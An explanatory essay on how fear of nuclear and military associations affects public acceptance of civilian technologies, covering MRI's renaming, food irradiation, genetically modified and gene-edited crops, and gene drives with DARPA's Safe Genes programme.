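In nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), atomic nuclei in a strong magnetic field absorb radio waves of a particular frequency and then give off a signal, which a computer can turn into a picture of the body. The scan uses no ionizing radiation, the kind that can damage DNA. The word "nuclear" refers only to the nuclei of the patient's hydrogen atoms.

Physicists and chemists had used the name "nuclear magnetic resonance" (NMR) for decades before anyone scanned a patient. In 1973 Paul Lauterbur, the American chemist who proposed using NMR to make pictures, suggested calling the technique "zeugmatography," from a Greek word for joining. His colleagues preferred the familiar term, and by the end of the 1970s they called the technique NMR imaging.

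The scanners then moved from laboratories into American hospitals, soon after the Three Mile Island accident and at the height of a campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals. In *From Numbers to Pictures*, a sociologist's history based partly on interviews with four of the developers, Joyce (2006) reports that prospective patients and people living near hospitals doubted assurances that the machines had nothing to do with nuclear power or weapons. American physicians and hospital administrators therefore promoted a new name, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). John Mallard, who led a Scottish team, recalled that "nuclear was associated with bombs and wars and God knows what."

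Other accounts mostly agree. MRI Questions' *MR vs MRI vs NMR* says the word "nuclear" had largely gone by the mid-1980s, "at least partially" because of patients' concerns, and Radiopaedia's *MRI*, an entry in a radiology reference work, gives the same explanation. Later writers may be repeating earlier ones, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Joyce relies on recollections and previous histories, with no survey of patients from the time or count of people who refused a scan, so it is easier to show that doctors expected the word to frighten people than that it did.

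Professional rivalry may also have contributed to the name change. When the machines arrived, it was unclear which hospital department should run them. Specialists in nuclear medicine, who give patients small amounts of radioactive material and track it through the body, had a claim because they understood the physics. Lauterbur remembered them saying that radiologists "just looked at fuzzy pictures." The radiologists won and had the technology changed to suit them, with grey images in place of the developers' bright colours and no more printed tables of numbers. According to Fonar, the company of the MRI pioneer Raymond Damadian, the medical community wanted "nuclear" removed from the name because it suggested radioactivity, while radiologists wanted "imaging" added to mark the scan as their kind of technology.

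Dropping "nuclear" would also have weakened nuclear medicine's claim to the machines, but Joyce, who documents the rivalry, does not give this as the reason for the change. None of these accounts attributes the new name to confusion with nuclear medicine either, although avoiding that confusion would have justified it even without any association with bombs. A patient sent for a "nuclear" scan in a hospital with a nuclear medicine department could easily have expected a radioactive injection.

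The usual story is therefore probably right about why "nuclear" was dropped from the name of MRI, but it doesn't fully explain why "imaging" was added. It also doesn't specify whether people feared bombs, reactors or radioactivity in general. European scientists and physicians whom Joyce met were unimpressed by the name change, and some called it "American silliness."

### Whether the new name mattered

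*MRIs and the Perception of Risk* calls the change of name the most important safety decision concerning MRI and notes that use of the scans has flourished since. (It dates the change to the late 1970s, which seems inconsistent with Joyce's history.) But MRI also shows soft tissue in detail without ionizing radiation, and hospitals would have wanted it under almost any name. The new name spread so quickly that there is no good comparison with hospitals that kept the old one.

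Nuclear medicine is the closest comparison, since it kept the word "nuclear" and does use radioactive material. It grew even while hydrogen bomb tests were spreading fallout around the world. *Building the atomic clinic*, a history of the field after the Second World War, describes how radioactive tracers, better cameras and portable generators of a useful isotope, technetium-99m, expanded its diagnostic role between 1955 and 1965. Fear may have slowed the growth. *Nuclear Medicine in the Philippines* attributes a more cautious use of nuclear energy in medicine to Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the later reactor accidents, but also to slow progress in detectors and radioactive drugs.

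Many people still believe that MRI involves radiation, even though the word "nuclear" was dropped from its name. In a 2025 survey, *Development and psychometric evaluation of the fear of medical imaging radiation scale*, 74% of respondents thought so. Some of them may have been thinking of radio waves, which are a form of non-ionizing radiation, but 26% also believed that ultrasound, which uses sound, involves radiation. People who knew more about which scans use radiation tended to be more afraid, possibly because they had a clearer idea of the real risks. Many patients apparently think that MRI irradiates them and have the scan anyway, much as people accept X-rays, so its success doesn't depend on patients understanding it.

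### Why irradiated food is rare

Food irradiation uses gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams to kill bacteria, parasites and insects in food. At the energies regulators permit, it does not make the food radioactive. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Food Irradiation Messages* (2016) lists the US Food and Drug Administration, the Department of Agriculture and the World Health Organization among the bodies that have approved the technology. A review hosted by the National Mango Board (2022), an industry body, also lists the IAEA and the Codex Alimentarius, the international food code, which adopted a standard for irradiated food in the 1980s.

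Food irradiation still has one real link to nuclear hazards. Some irradiation plants get their gamma rays from cobalt-60, which reactors produce, and a thief could use the cobalt to contaminate a neighbourhood. This risk is a reason to guard the plants or to use electron beams, which need no radioactive material, but it has no bearing on whether the food is safe.

American regulators approved irradiation of pork in 1986 and of poultry in the early 1990s, and allowed it for raw meat in general from February 2000. Food companies were slow to use these permissions, as Frenzen, Majchrowicz and colleagues noted in *Consumer Acceptance of Irradiated Meat and Poultry Products* (2000). One reason was that they feared the public's reaction. Fox, Hayes and colleagues wrote in *Experimental Methods in Consumer Preference Studies* (1996) that the major companies had decided against irradiation, often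 under threat of boycott.

Practical problems matter too. The treatment was cheap, at an estimated one to three cents per pound in 1989, but shipping added to the price. Food Safety News' *Is It Time to Accept Food Irradiation* describes a shortage of plants that left beef processors to choose between one in Iowa and one in Florida. Carol Tucker-Foreman, a consumer advocate, told the same outlet that companies avoided irradiation because of its cost and the compulsory label, and because meat treated without great precision "doesn't taste very good." The National Provisioner's *Historical Perspectives of Gamma Irradiation* supports the complaint about taste. Its writer recalled test samples that smelled of "wet dog" and "burning chicken feathers" after doses of 3 and 5 kilograys. The lower dose was the limit American regulators set when they first approved irradiation of poultry.

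Surveys differ widely on whether shoppers would buy irradiated food. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Food Irradiation Messages* cites several in which fewer than half of respondents, given little or no information, said they would. In a telephone survey that Fox and his colleagues reported in 1996, 75% of 182 adults chose irradiated pork over ordinary pork. Agri Marketing, a trade magazine, reported that 32% of people favoured irradiation if they received no brochure about it and about two-thirds if they did. Most people have never had a chance to buy irradiated food, so these answers are probably easy to change.

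### Bidding for a pork sandwich

Auctions avoid some of the weakness of surveys because people bid real money for food they then have to eat. In *Consumer Preferences for Food Irradiation* (Fox, Hayes and Shogren, 2002), 87 food shoppers from Ames, Iowa, each received an ordinary pork sandwich, with the usual small chance of carrying the parasite Trichinella. They could bid to exchange it for an irradiated one guaranteed not to cause trichinosis, the disease caused by the parasite. There were ten rounds of sealed bids, any one of which could be the round that counted. In that round, the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid, which gives people a reason to bid what the exchange is worth to them.

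Everyone first read a neutral description of irradiation, the parasite and the odds of infection. After the fifth round, 18 people read a favourable text based on material from the American Council on Science and Health. It described how irradiation destroys bacteria and can save lives, and listed endorsements by the Food and Drug Administration, the American Medical Association and the World Health Organization. Another 19 read an unfavourable text from Food and Water, Inc., a campaigning group. It suggested that irradiation might cause cancer or reduce nutrients, and pointed out that proper cooking also makes meat safe. The remaining 50 read both.

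Bids rose after the favourable text and fell after the unfavourable one. Among people who read both, bids fell and kept falling. Iowa State University's *Negative Information Outweighs Positive in Food Safety Controversies* (2001) reports that 63% of this group were bidding nothing by the end. The effect of reading both texts did not differ significantly from that of reading only the unfavourable text, even though the bidders knew that the unfavourable text came from an advocacy group.

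Rousu and Shogren (2006), in *Valuing Conflicting Public Information About a New Technology*, later used the same bids to estimate who would choose irradiated pork in a shop. They assumed an irradiated pork sandwich would cost 30 cents more than a $2 ordinary one, and compared the bids immediately before and after the texts.

| Text | Bidders | Would choose irradiated pork before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
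| Favourable | 18 | 39% | 56% |
| Unfavourable | 19 | 26% | 5% |
| Both | 50 | 38% | 18% |

The first two groups are so small that the fall from 26% to 5% reflects only four people changing their minds, and the rise from 39% to 56% only three. The result for the people who read both texts is more reliable, since ten of the 50 switched away from irradiated pork and nobody switched towards it. Rousu and Shogren also calculated that the favourable text cut the average value of the unfavourable one by 68%, from 38 cents per person to 12. However, they could not rule out that the two values were the same, so the figure is a poor guide to how much favourable information can offset unfavourable information.

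Most people were willing to buy irradiated pork when they were given no campaigners' text. In the earlier auctions that Fox and his colleagues described in 1996, 38 of 44 people bid for it, and the average bid rose from 44 cents to 73 cents by the tenth round. Other students bid a similar amount, 66 cents, for meat screened for Salmonella by an unnamed process, although the two auctions offered different reductions in risk. The researchers also ran the auction in reverse, giving people irradiated pork and letting them bid for ordinary pork. Only five of 29 students bid, all less than 15 cents, but 11 of the 15 other adults did, and some bid more than $2. The samples were small, and many of the students were in science and engineering, but a campaign was evidently not the only source of aversion.

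A bid of zero doesn't prove fear of irradiation, either. The researchers in 1996 put the chance of trichinosis from the ordinary sandwich at about 1 in 2.6 million. At that risk, the average final bid in that auction, 69 cents, amounts to paying about $1.8 million to avoid one case. A shopper who cooks pork properly could sensibly see no reason to pay extra. Since nobody could bid less than zero, this shopper would have made the same bid as one who would have paid to avoid the irradiated sandwich.

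The unfavourable text discussed radiation, cancer and nutrition, and is not known to have appealed to fear of the bomb. The auctions are therefore good evidence that a frightening message about a technology can outweigh a reassuring one, but only indirect evidence that fear of nuclear weapons spreads to civilian uses.

### Food and the word "nuclear"

More recent experiments come closer to testing spillover, though from nuclear power rather than weapons. In *Renewable bites*, Folwarczny, Gasiorowska and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate the healthiness of food from various kitchen appliances on a scale from −100 to 100. Some participants read that a factory had made the appliances using nuclear energy, others that it had used wind energy, and a control group read nothing about the energy source. A factory's energy source doesn't change how its appliances work, so the information was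 irrelevant to how healthy the food was.

In the first experiment, with 120 people, the average rating was 11.6 for nuclear, 31.0 for the control group and 37.6 for wind. In the second, with 304 people in the final analysis, the gap between nuclear and the control group shrank to about 8 points, and the difference between nuclear and wind was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment, with 1,515 people, named specific dishes, such as steak medallions with roasted vegetables from an air fryer. The control group read about "electric energy," so that every group read about an energy source. Food linked to nuclear energy scored about 7 points lower for healthiness than food linked to electricity and 6.5 points lower than food linked to wind. Participants also rated it 0.58 points riskier than food linked to electricity on an 11-point scale, and this higher perceived risk statistically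 accounted for about half of the difference in healthiness scores.

A seven-point difference on a 200-point scale is small, but the size of the third sample makes it hard to dismiss. It reflects stigma rather than justified concern, because nothing harmful could have reached the food. Folwarczny and colleagues interpret it as magical contagion, the intuition that things pass on some essence by contact. They had expected a stronger effect when nuclear power ran the appliance at home than when it ran a distant factory, but found no difference. That result fits the affect heuristic at least as well, since a bad feeling about a word need not fade with distance. The researchers accept that simply mentioning nuclear energy, without connecting it to the food, might have had the same effect, and that fear or disgust could be involved. They measured ratings rather than purchases, and few shoppers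 learn what powered the factory that made their microwave.

### What could explain the contrast

Several things might explain why people accept scans more readily than irradiated food, but only the name has had a fairly clean test. Folwarczny and colleagues kept everything about the food the same and found that the word "nuclear" made it seem slightly less healthy. That effect is too small to explain why most large hospitals offer the scans but few shops sell irradiated food, and nuclear medicine prospered without changing its name. "Irradiated" may be a more damaging word on food, but it also describes what happened to the food, so a shopper who reacts to it is reacting to the process as well as the name.

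Patients have more to gain from a scan than shoppers do from irradiated food. A scan may find a tumour, while irradiated pork removes a risk that most people never notice. A result in the 1996 report weakly suggests that this difference matters. Students in Seattle, bidding about six months after an outbreak of E. coli from undercooked hamburgers, offered an average of $1.20 in the tenth round for screened meat, almost twice as much as students bidding to avoid Salmonella. But the meat was screened rather than irradiated, and the descriptions of the risk also differed.

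People who refuse irradiated food also have better alternatives than patients who refuse a scan. The bidders in Ames already had an ordinary sandwich, and anyone can cook pork thoroughly. A patient who refuses a scan may face surgery or an undiagnosed illness. Damadian originally hoped NMR would replace surgery and biopsies in cancer care.

Trust in doctors is also a plausible explanation, but the auctions are slight evidence against a simple version of it, since an endorsement from the American Medical Association was not enough to sustain bids for the irradiated sandwich. In a survey reported by Agri Marketing, the same brochure persuaded 66% of readers when it appeared to come from industry and 67% when it appeared to come from the Department of Agriculture. However, a printed endorsement is very different from advice from one's own doctor, which no auction tested.

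Benefit, trust and a lack of good alternatives all make people more likely to accept medical scans than irradiated food, so comparing the two cannot show which factor matters most. Manufacturers also irradiate syringes and surgical gloves to sterilise them, and the public rarely objects, but few patients know about it. A better test would be to offer clearly labelled irradiated meals to hospital patients with weak immune systems, who have more to gain from them than most people, and have doctors recommend the meals to a random half.

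## Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified crops have no military origin, so they can't show how fear of a weapon spreads, but they can help show whether fear spreads in other ways: between products made with the same technique, from a company's past to its later products, and from one purpose, such as protecting seed sales, to another, such as feeding malnourished children. A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have changed directly, usually by adding a gene from another species. Farmers began planting these crops on a large scale in 1996, mostly soybeans, maize and cotton modified to survive a weedkiller or kill insects.

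### Insulin and tomatoes

People with diabetes were injecting human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria more than a decade before shoppers could buy genetically modified food. American regulators approved this insulin in 1982, and it gradually replaced most of the insulin taken from the pancreases of pigs and cattle, which had been the source until then. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2024) cites it as a well-known success of transgenesis, the transfer of genes between species, which is also how most GM crops are made.

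People accepted insulin made by gene splicing even though the technique had caused alarm, little of which seems to have reached patients. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some gene-splicing research at Harvard for several months. Two years later, strict federal safety rules led a Harvard team trying to make human insulin to work in a secure enough laboratory at Porton Down, an English site known for biological warfare research.

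Surveys show the same preference for medical uses. In the 2010 Eurobarometer, a survey for the European Commission, 64% of respondents approved of gene therapy, but only 23% thought their country should encourage GM food, and 61% disagreed. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 57% of Americans approved of modifying animals to grow organs for transplants and 43% to make meat more nutritious, while 70% approved of modifying mosquitoes to limit disease. Respondents were judging genetic modification by its purpose rather than rejecting it in general.

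Like the scans in the previous section, insulin is something patients need and get from a doctor. Its real risks also differ from a crop's, because the modified bacteria stay in a sealed tank and the purified hormone cannot spread genes to a neighbour's field. But people have also accepted genetic modification in some foods, so a simple divide between medicine and food doesn't fit the evidence. Modified microbes have made the clotting enzyme for much of the world's cheese since the 1990s, with little protest. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a cheap tomato purée labelled as made from genetically modified tomatoes, and shoppers bought about 1.8 million cans. Sales collapsed after August 1998, when the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on television that modified potatoes had harmed rats. By then the disease in British beef had also damaged trust in official assurances about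 food. Many shoppers had bought the purée knowing it was genetically modified, so the label alone cannot explain why they stopped.

### Agent Orange

Monsanto, an American chemical company that became the best-known seller of GM seeds, had been one of the main makers of Agent Orange. The US military sprayed this herbicide, which was contaminated with highly toxic dioxin, over Vietnam in the 1960s to strip forests and destroy crops. In 1984 Monsanto and six other manufacturers agreed to pay $180 million to settle a lawsuit by veterans, without admitting liability. In 1996 Monsanto introduced soybeans genetically modified to survive its weedkiller, Roundup. Opponents could then present GM crops as the latest product of a company that had poisoned people.

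This history is somewhat relevant to whether to believe Monsanto's safety data, because a company's record is evidence of its honesty and care, but it has no bearing on whether a gene developed by a university is dangerous. Using it to judge safety is therefore reasonable for some crops, but becomes stigma when people do so for all genetically modified crops.

Fear carried over from a technology's military use can be hard to separate from objections to its civilian use, even for one crop. In 2014 American regulators approved maize and soybeans from Dow, a former maker of Agent Orange, that could survive the weedkiller 2,4-D. Critics called the maize "Agent Orange corn." The chemical had made up half of Agent Orange, but the notorious dioxin came from the other half, 2,4,5-T, which farmers were not going to use. The nickname suggested a danger that was largely absent. However, the US Department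 of Agriculture expected the new crops to increase the use of 2,4-D several times over, and people could object to that for reasons unrelated to the Vietnam War.

No one knows how much the association with Agent Orange reduced support for GM crops. Campaigners' repeated use of the comparison shows only that they expected it to persuade people. American farmers bought the seeds anyway, and within a few years most of the country's soybeans were genetically modified. Still, when the German company Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018, it dropped the Monsanto name, presumably because it considered the name a liability.

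### The seeds nobody sold

In March 1998 Delta and Pine Land, an American cotton-seed company, and the US Department of Agriculture received a patent on a way to make plants whose seeds would not sprout. Before selling its seeds, the company would treat them with the antibiotic tetracycline, which would switch on an enzyme that cut out a piece of DNA blocking a toxin gene. The toxin gene would then become active only late in the development of the next generation of seeds. A farmer could harvest a normal crop but could not replant any of it, and would have to buy new seed each year.

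The Rural Advancement Foundation International, a Canadian campaigning group, named the technology "Terminator," after the killer robot in the films. Two months after the patent, Monsanto agreed to buy Delta and Pine Land, so people came to associate the nickname with a company that already had a bad reputation. In October 1999 Monsanto publicly promised not to commercialise sterile seeds. The following year, the countries in the UN Convention on Biological Diversity recommended against field tests and sales until there was better evidence, and they reaffirmed this in 2006. Monsanto completed its purchase of Delta and Pine Land in 2007. No company had sold seeds that used the patent by the time it expired in 2015.

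People nevertheless came to believe that existing GM seeds were sterile. In late 1998, activists in the Indian state of Karnataka burned trial plots of Monsanto's insect-resistant cotton amid false rumours that it contained the Terminator genes. Three years later, officials in Gujarat found thousands of hectares of unlicensed cotton into which a local company had bred the same insect resistance, which would have been very difficult with sterile seeds.

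This is a clear case of spillover, since people blamed crops on sale for seed sterility, which existed only in a patent and some laboratory work. The underlying worry was more reasonable, because hundreds of millions of people depend on farms that save seed, and the patent's owners openly wanted to protect their sales. Sterility might also have had a benefit that many environmentalists would have welcomed, since a plant with sterile seeds is less likely to spread its added genes, but the association with corporate control left little room to discuss it.

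### Zambia's refusal of food aid

In 2002, drought and failed harvests left more than two million Zambians in need of food. The United States offered maize, some of it genetically modified, through the UN World Food Programme. President Levy Mwanawasa refused it, saying that hunger did not justify giving his people "poison." The government then sent Zambian scientists to the United States, Europe and South Africa to study the matter, and confirmed the refusal after they reported back.

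The government gave several reasons. Americans had eaten the maize for years without evident harm, but mostly in processed foods or through animals fed on it. Poor Zambians ate maize at nearly every meal, and many were already in bad health. Farmers might also plant some of the grain, which would cross with local varieties, and Zambia had no biosafety law to deal with this. The government also feared losing European customers for the country's farm exports.

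Milling the maize into flour would have prevented anyone from planting it. Zimbabwe, Malawi and Mozambique accepted modified maize on roughly that condition, but Zambia refused even the flour. This suggests that fear for people's health, or distrust of the donors, mattered more than the risk to local maize. Little evidence supported the health fear, and the government was weighing it against the certain harm of hunger. The World Food Programme replaced much of the maize with unmodified food, and the mass starvation that some had predicted did not happen. The refusal was therefore less disastrous than critics often suggest, but aid workers had to find other food during a crisis, and hungry villagers looted at least one store of the rejected maize.

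### Golden Rice

Golden Rice contains added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. PhilRice (2024), the Philippine government's rice research institute, estimates that vitamin A deficiency affects more than 15% of Filipino children under six and that the rice could double the vitamin A intake of children in the poorest 40% of the population. PhilRice leads the project, so it has an interest in these figures. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve the rice for commercial growing. Regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already judged it safe to eat.

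MASIPAG, a Philippine network of farmers and scientists, went to court in 2022 with Greenpeace and other groups. On 17 April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024) revoked the permit to grow Golden Rice and stopped work on Bt eggplant, which contains a bacterial gene that protects it from a common insect pest. The judges did not find that either crop had harmed anyone. They ruled partly on procedural grounds. The committee that endorsed a field trial of the rice in Isabela province should have included a local elected official, but PhilRice, which held the permit, added one only after receiving it. Because of the possible risks, the judges refused to overlook the lapse. They also applied the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty counts in favour of protecting the environment, and required proof of safety before any more of either crop was grown.

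The court also barred all new applications to test, grow, import or process any GM organism until the government had improved its monitoring. The ban would have been a legal form of indiscriminate backlash, but the people who had sued were among those who objected to it. The Inquirer's *CA*, a newspaper report on the amended ruling of August 2024, explains that they asked the court to change the order because Philippine livestock depend on imported GM maize and soya. The judges removed the ban, saying they had considered evidence on only two crops and other applicants had had no chance to be heard.

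The ban on those two crops remained, although the rice was designed to help poor children. According to the Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025), the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025, while GM maize had spread to 741,000 hectares. The maize, grown largely for animal feed, would probably not have spread so widely if the public had been hostile to all GM crops. Organised groups brought the court case, and opponents had reason to focus on rice because it is the national staple.

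Distrust of companies spread to publicly developed crops. After the amended ruling, Greenpeace praised the court for serving Filipinos rather than agrochemical companies and accused the crops' supporters of forcing Western products on the country. The agrochemical company Syngenta holds commercial rights to Golden Rice, but it licensed the technology free of charge for small farmers in developing countries, who may save and replant the seed.

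The same argument reappeared after regulators approved another modified rice, enriched with iron and zinc. In Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026), a MASIPAG officer warned that corporate-owned GM crops would replace traditional seeds and trap farmers in debt. But PhilRice and the International Rice Research Institute, a nonprofit, had developed this rice. MASIPAG also argued that malnutrition comes from poverty and that the government should tackle poverty instead, an argument that doesn't depend on who owns the seed.

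The suspension also doesn't explain most of the delay in getting Golden Rice to farmers. Researchers announced the first version in 2000, but it contained too little beta-carotene to be of much use. They later abandoned one improved line because it yielded poorly in field trials.

### Moral conviction or weak knowledge

Some opponents may reject GM food on principle. *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) reports a survey of Americans in which 64% opposed GM food. Of these opponents, 71% (45% of the whole sample) agreed that it should be prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. These "absolutists" were more easily disgusted in general than other people, and more disgusted by the thought of eating GM food. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin), which reports a later survey of 1,599 people,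 found even higher shares of such opponents in France (93.1%) and Germany (87.4%).

If this is right, new evidence of safety should change few opponents' minds. But Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the American data and found that perceived harm accounted for 30 times as much of the variation in absolutists' moral judgements as disgust did. Someone who thinks GM food is dangerous may tick "no matter how great the benefits" to express strong opposition. Scott and her co-authors replied that Gray and Schein had misread their claim and that the figure of 30 was wrong. Other psychologists have since reported that people thinking about GM food mostly feel worry and suspicion, and rarely disgust. The surveys show that many people describe their opposition as unconditional, but they are weaker evidence that it is unconditional, especially as most Americans regularly eat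 food with modified ingredients.

Another possibility is that opponents misunderstand the science. In *Extreme Opponents of Genetically Modified Foods Know the Least but Think They Know the Most* (2019), Philip Fernbach and colleagues, including Scott, Inbar and Rozin, tested a representative sample of American adults on general science and genetics. The more strongly people opposed GM food, the lower they tended to score and the better they thought they understood the subject. The researchers found similar results in France and Germany and for gene therapy, but not for climate change.

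The test measured textbook science, though, and a farmer who scored badly on it might still know a great deal about seed contracts and resistant weeds. The result is also a correlation. People who distrust scientific institutions may both learn less science and oppose GM food, in which case lessons in genetics would not reduce their distrust. Still, in another 2019 study, by Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues, students became more favourable to GM food after spending five weeks learning about its science. Students are probably easier to persuade than committed campaigners, but the finding is evidence against the idea that most opposition is immovable.

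### Reasons other than stigma

Many objections concern what companies and farmers do with GM crops, and some of these are well founded. Patents give seed companies power over farmers. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that an Indiana farmer could not grow new crops from the offspring of Monsanto's patented soybeans without permission. Companies did not need the Terminator to stop farmers from replanting. Strict regulation may have concentrated this power further, since Regnault-Roger and colleagues put the cost of developing a GM crop for European approval at several tens of millions of euros, which few firms except large multinationals can afford.

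Concern about herbicides is justified for crops designed to withstand them. When farmers spray the same herbicide year after year, resistant weeds survive and spread, so farmers spray more or switch to other chemicals. In a 2016 report, the US National Academies called these weeds a major agricultural problem but found no evidence that GM foods on the market were more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. The concern doesn't apply to Golden Rice or to insect-resistant crops, which have often reduced insecticide use.

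Stigma among foreign customers can give a country a good economic reason to avoid a GM crop, even if it considers the crop safe. In 2006 American officials found traces of an unapproved GM rice from Bayer in the commercial supply. Japan and European countries restricted imports, prices fell, and in 2011 Bayer agreed to pay American rice growers up to $750 million. Zambia's worry about its exports was therefore plausible.

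### Gene-edited crops and the older label

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place, most often with a tool called CRISPR. Many edited plants contain no gene from another species. According to Regnault-Roger and colleagues, 92% of reported uses in plants are small changes that disable a gene, and standard tests generally can't distinguish them from natural mutations. Developers hoped these plants would avoid the reputation of GM crops.

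Consumers who hear about both genetic modification and genome editing don't seem to distinguish them much. In *CRISPR versus GMOs*, a 2018 survey in five countries, Aaron Shew and colleagues found that people valued food made with either technique about equally, and substantially less than conventional food. The share willing to eat both ranged from 30% in France to 56% in the United States. Asking about the two together may have encouraged people to treat them alike. Outside the survey, many people had no opinion to transfer from one technique to the other. A 2019 Eurobarometer found that 60% of Europeans had heard of GM ingredients in food, but only 21% had heard of genome editing.

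European law at first gave edited plants the old label. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that they fell under the rules on GM organisms, which dated from 2001. The EU adopted a new regulation on 17 June 2026, but the European Commission notes that it will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the old rules. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), a summary of the regulation, describes two categories:

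| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants included | Limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced | More extensive or complex changes |
| Before sale | Check that the plant qualifies | Risk assessment and authorisation |
| Labels | Seed bags only | Full GMO labelling and traceability |
| Organic farming | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Plants with genes from species they could not breed with stay entirely under the older rules. The European Parliament and Council's regulation, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), also takes account of what a plant is for. It excludes plants designed to tolerate herbicides from category 1, however small the edit, because of resistant weeds and heavier spraying. It also excludes plants designed to produce a known insecticide, which might harm pollinators. These exclusions come close to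 putting the distinction between justified concern and stigma into law, since the extra scrutiny is based on a specific hazard, while the ban in organic farming is based on the technique.

Edited crops have only partly escaped the GM label. The regulation still classes them as GM organisms, though it exempts category 1 from most GM rules, and opponents quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) condemned the vote as an attack on the rights of consumers and breeders. Food from category 1 plants will carry no label that might frighten shoppers, but this also takes away their choice, and people who later learn what they have been eating may feel deceived. The same dispute exists in England. In November 2026 the campaign group GMWatch reported in *Court papers reveal Defra’s secret bid* that the government had kept its policy of not requiring labels on gene-edited food, weeks after a court found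 that it had made its gene-editing regulations unlawfully. Developers may have less to fear from labels than they think, since opposition to GM food fell in Vermont after the state made labels compulsory.

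## Gene drives and military funding

A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring, which lets it spread through a wild population. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) became the technology's largest government funder about two years after scientists first made it work in insects, although it did not come from the military. The case can therefore help show whether military funding makes people fear a civilian technology when nobody is known to have built a weapon with it.

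### How a drive spreads

Most animals carry their chromosomes in pairs, one from each parent, and pass on one of each pair. A gene on only one of the two therefore reaches about half of the offspring. *Risks associated with CRISPR homing gene drive* (Courtier-Orgogozo, 2025) explains how the most developed kind of gene drive avoids this limit. The drive is a piece of inserted DNA that includes the instructions for CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. In the cells that produce eggs and sperm, CRISPR cuts the partner chromosome at the matching place, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. Both chromosomes then carry the drive, so nearly all offspring inherit it.

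Suppose that 1% of the copies of a gene in a mosquito population are modified, that the mosquitoes mate at random and that the change does them no harm. With ordinary inheritance, the share stays at about 1%. With a perfect drive, a mosquito passes on an unmodified copy only if it inherited unmodified copies from both parents. The chance of that is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, so the modified share doubles to about 2% in one generation. The unmodified share is squared again in each later generation.

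| Generation | Modified share, ordinary gene | Modified share, perfect drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1% | 14.9% |
| 6 | 1% | 47.4% |
| 8 | 1% | 92.4% |
| 10 | 1% | over 99.9% |

Real drives spread less smoothly because the copying sometimes fails and some mosquitoes evolve resistance to the cut. Courtier-Orgogozo cites modelling in which a drive released at low frequency reaches the whole population in about 10–15 generations, or a couple of years for many insects.

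### The purpose against malaria

Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, 95% of them in Africa, according to *No Mosquito in the Ointment* (2025), an article in T-Invariant, a Russian science publication critical of the Kremlin. Mosquitoes have evolved resistance to many insecticides. A gene drive could reduce the mosquito population or change the mosquitoes so they no longer carry the parasite.

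Reducing the mosquito population is the more advanced approach. One drive disrupts *doublesex*, a gene that female mosquitoes need to develop normally. Females with two altered copies neither bite nor lay eggs, while males are unaffected and keep spreading the drive. It wiped out populations in large indoor cages within a year. Scientists at Tanzania's Ifakara Health Institute are pursuing the other approach, which is to create mosquitoes that cannot transmit malaria, as allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026) reports. As of Courtier-Orgogozo's 2025 review, nobody had released a gene drive into the wild.

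### Why a drive would make a poor weapon against people

A gene drive spreads only when its carriers reproduce. Ten human generations, at 25 years each, take 250 years, so an attacker could not use a drive to alter an enemy population on any useful timescale. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped to propose CRISPR-based drives, also argues in *Gene Drive Technology* (2018) that genetic sequencing easily detects a drive, that scientists can counter it by overwriting the unwanted change, and that seed farms and selective breeding protect agriculture. He thinks the main danger is that secretive research, exaggerated fear or an unauthorised release could destroy public trust.

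This argument is strong for direct attacks on people but weaker for indirect ones. Insects breed quickly, and Scientific American's *U.S. Defense Agencies Grapple with Gene Drives* describes the possibility of insects that transmit diseases more effectively or deliver toxins. Farmers who save their own seed also lack the protection of commercial seed farms, although drives are hard to make in plants, many of which pollinate themselves or grow from cuttings.

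Esvelt's confidence about countermeasures also needs some qualification. *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations*, a 2014 paper by Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues, proposed a "reversal" drive that would overwrite an earlier one. But Esvelt warned in Scientific American's *U.S. Military Preps for Gene Drives Run Amok*, published before the DARPA awards, that a reversal drive "will always play catch-up" as the unwanted one spreads. Restoring a mosquito's genes would not necessarily restore the ecosystem either. The possibility of hostile use is therefore real enough to justify some defensive research, even though a gene drive would be a slow and conspicuous weapon.

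### DARPA's Safe Genes programme

DARPA announced its Safe Genes programme in September 2016 and chose seven research teams in July 2017. The agency said in *Building the Safe Genes Toolkit* (2017) that it planned to spend $65 million over four years. The teams were to find ways to control gene editors in living things, develop drugs that block them, and remove unwanted engineered genes from populations. They were not to release any organisms into the environment.

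The stated purpose of DARPA's Safe Genes programme was defensive. Its web page mentions protecting troops and the American homeland from accidental or deliberate misuse of gene editing. Renee Wegrzyn, who managed the programme, was more concerned about accidents than attacks, as was Esvelt, who led one of the teams and expected "bioerror" rather than bioterror.

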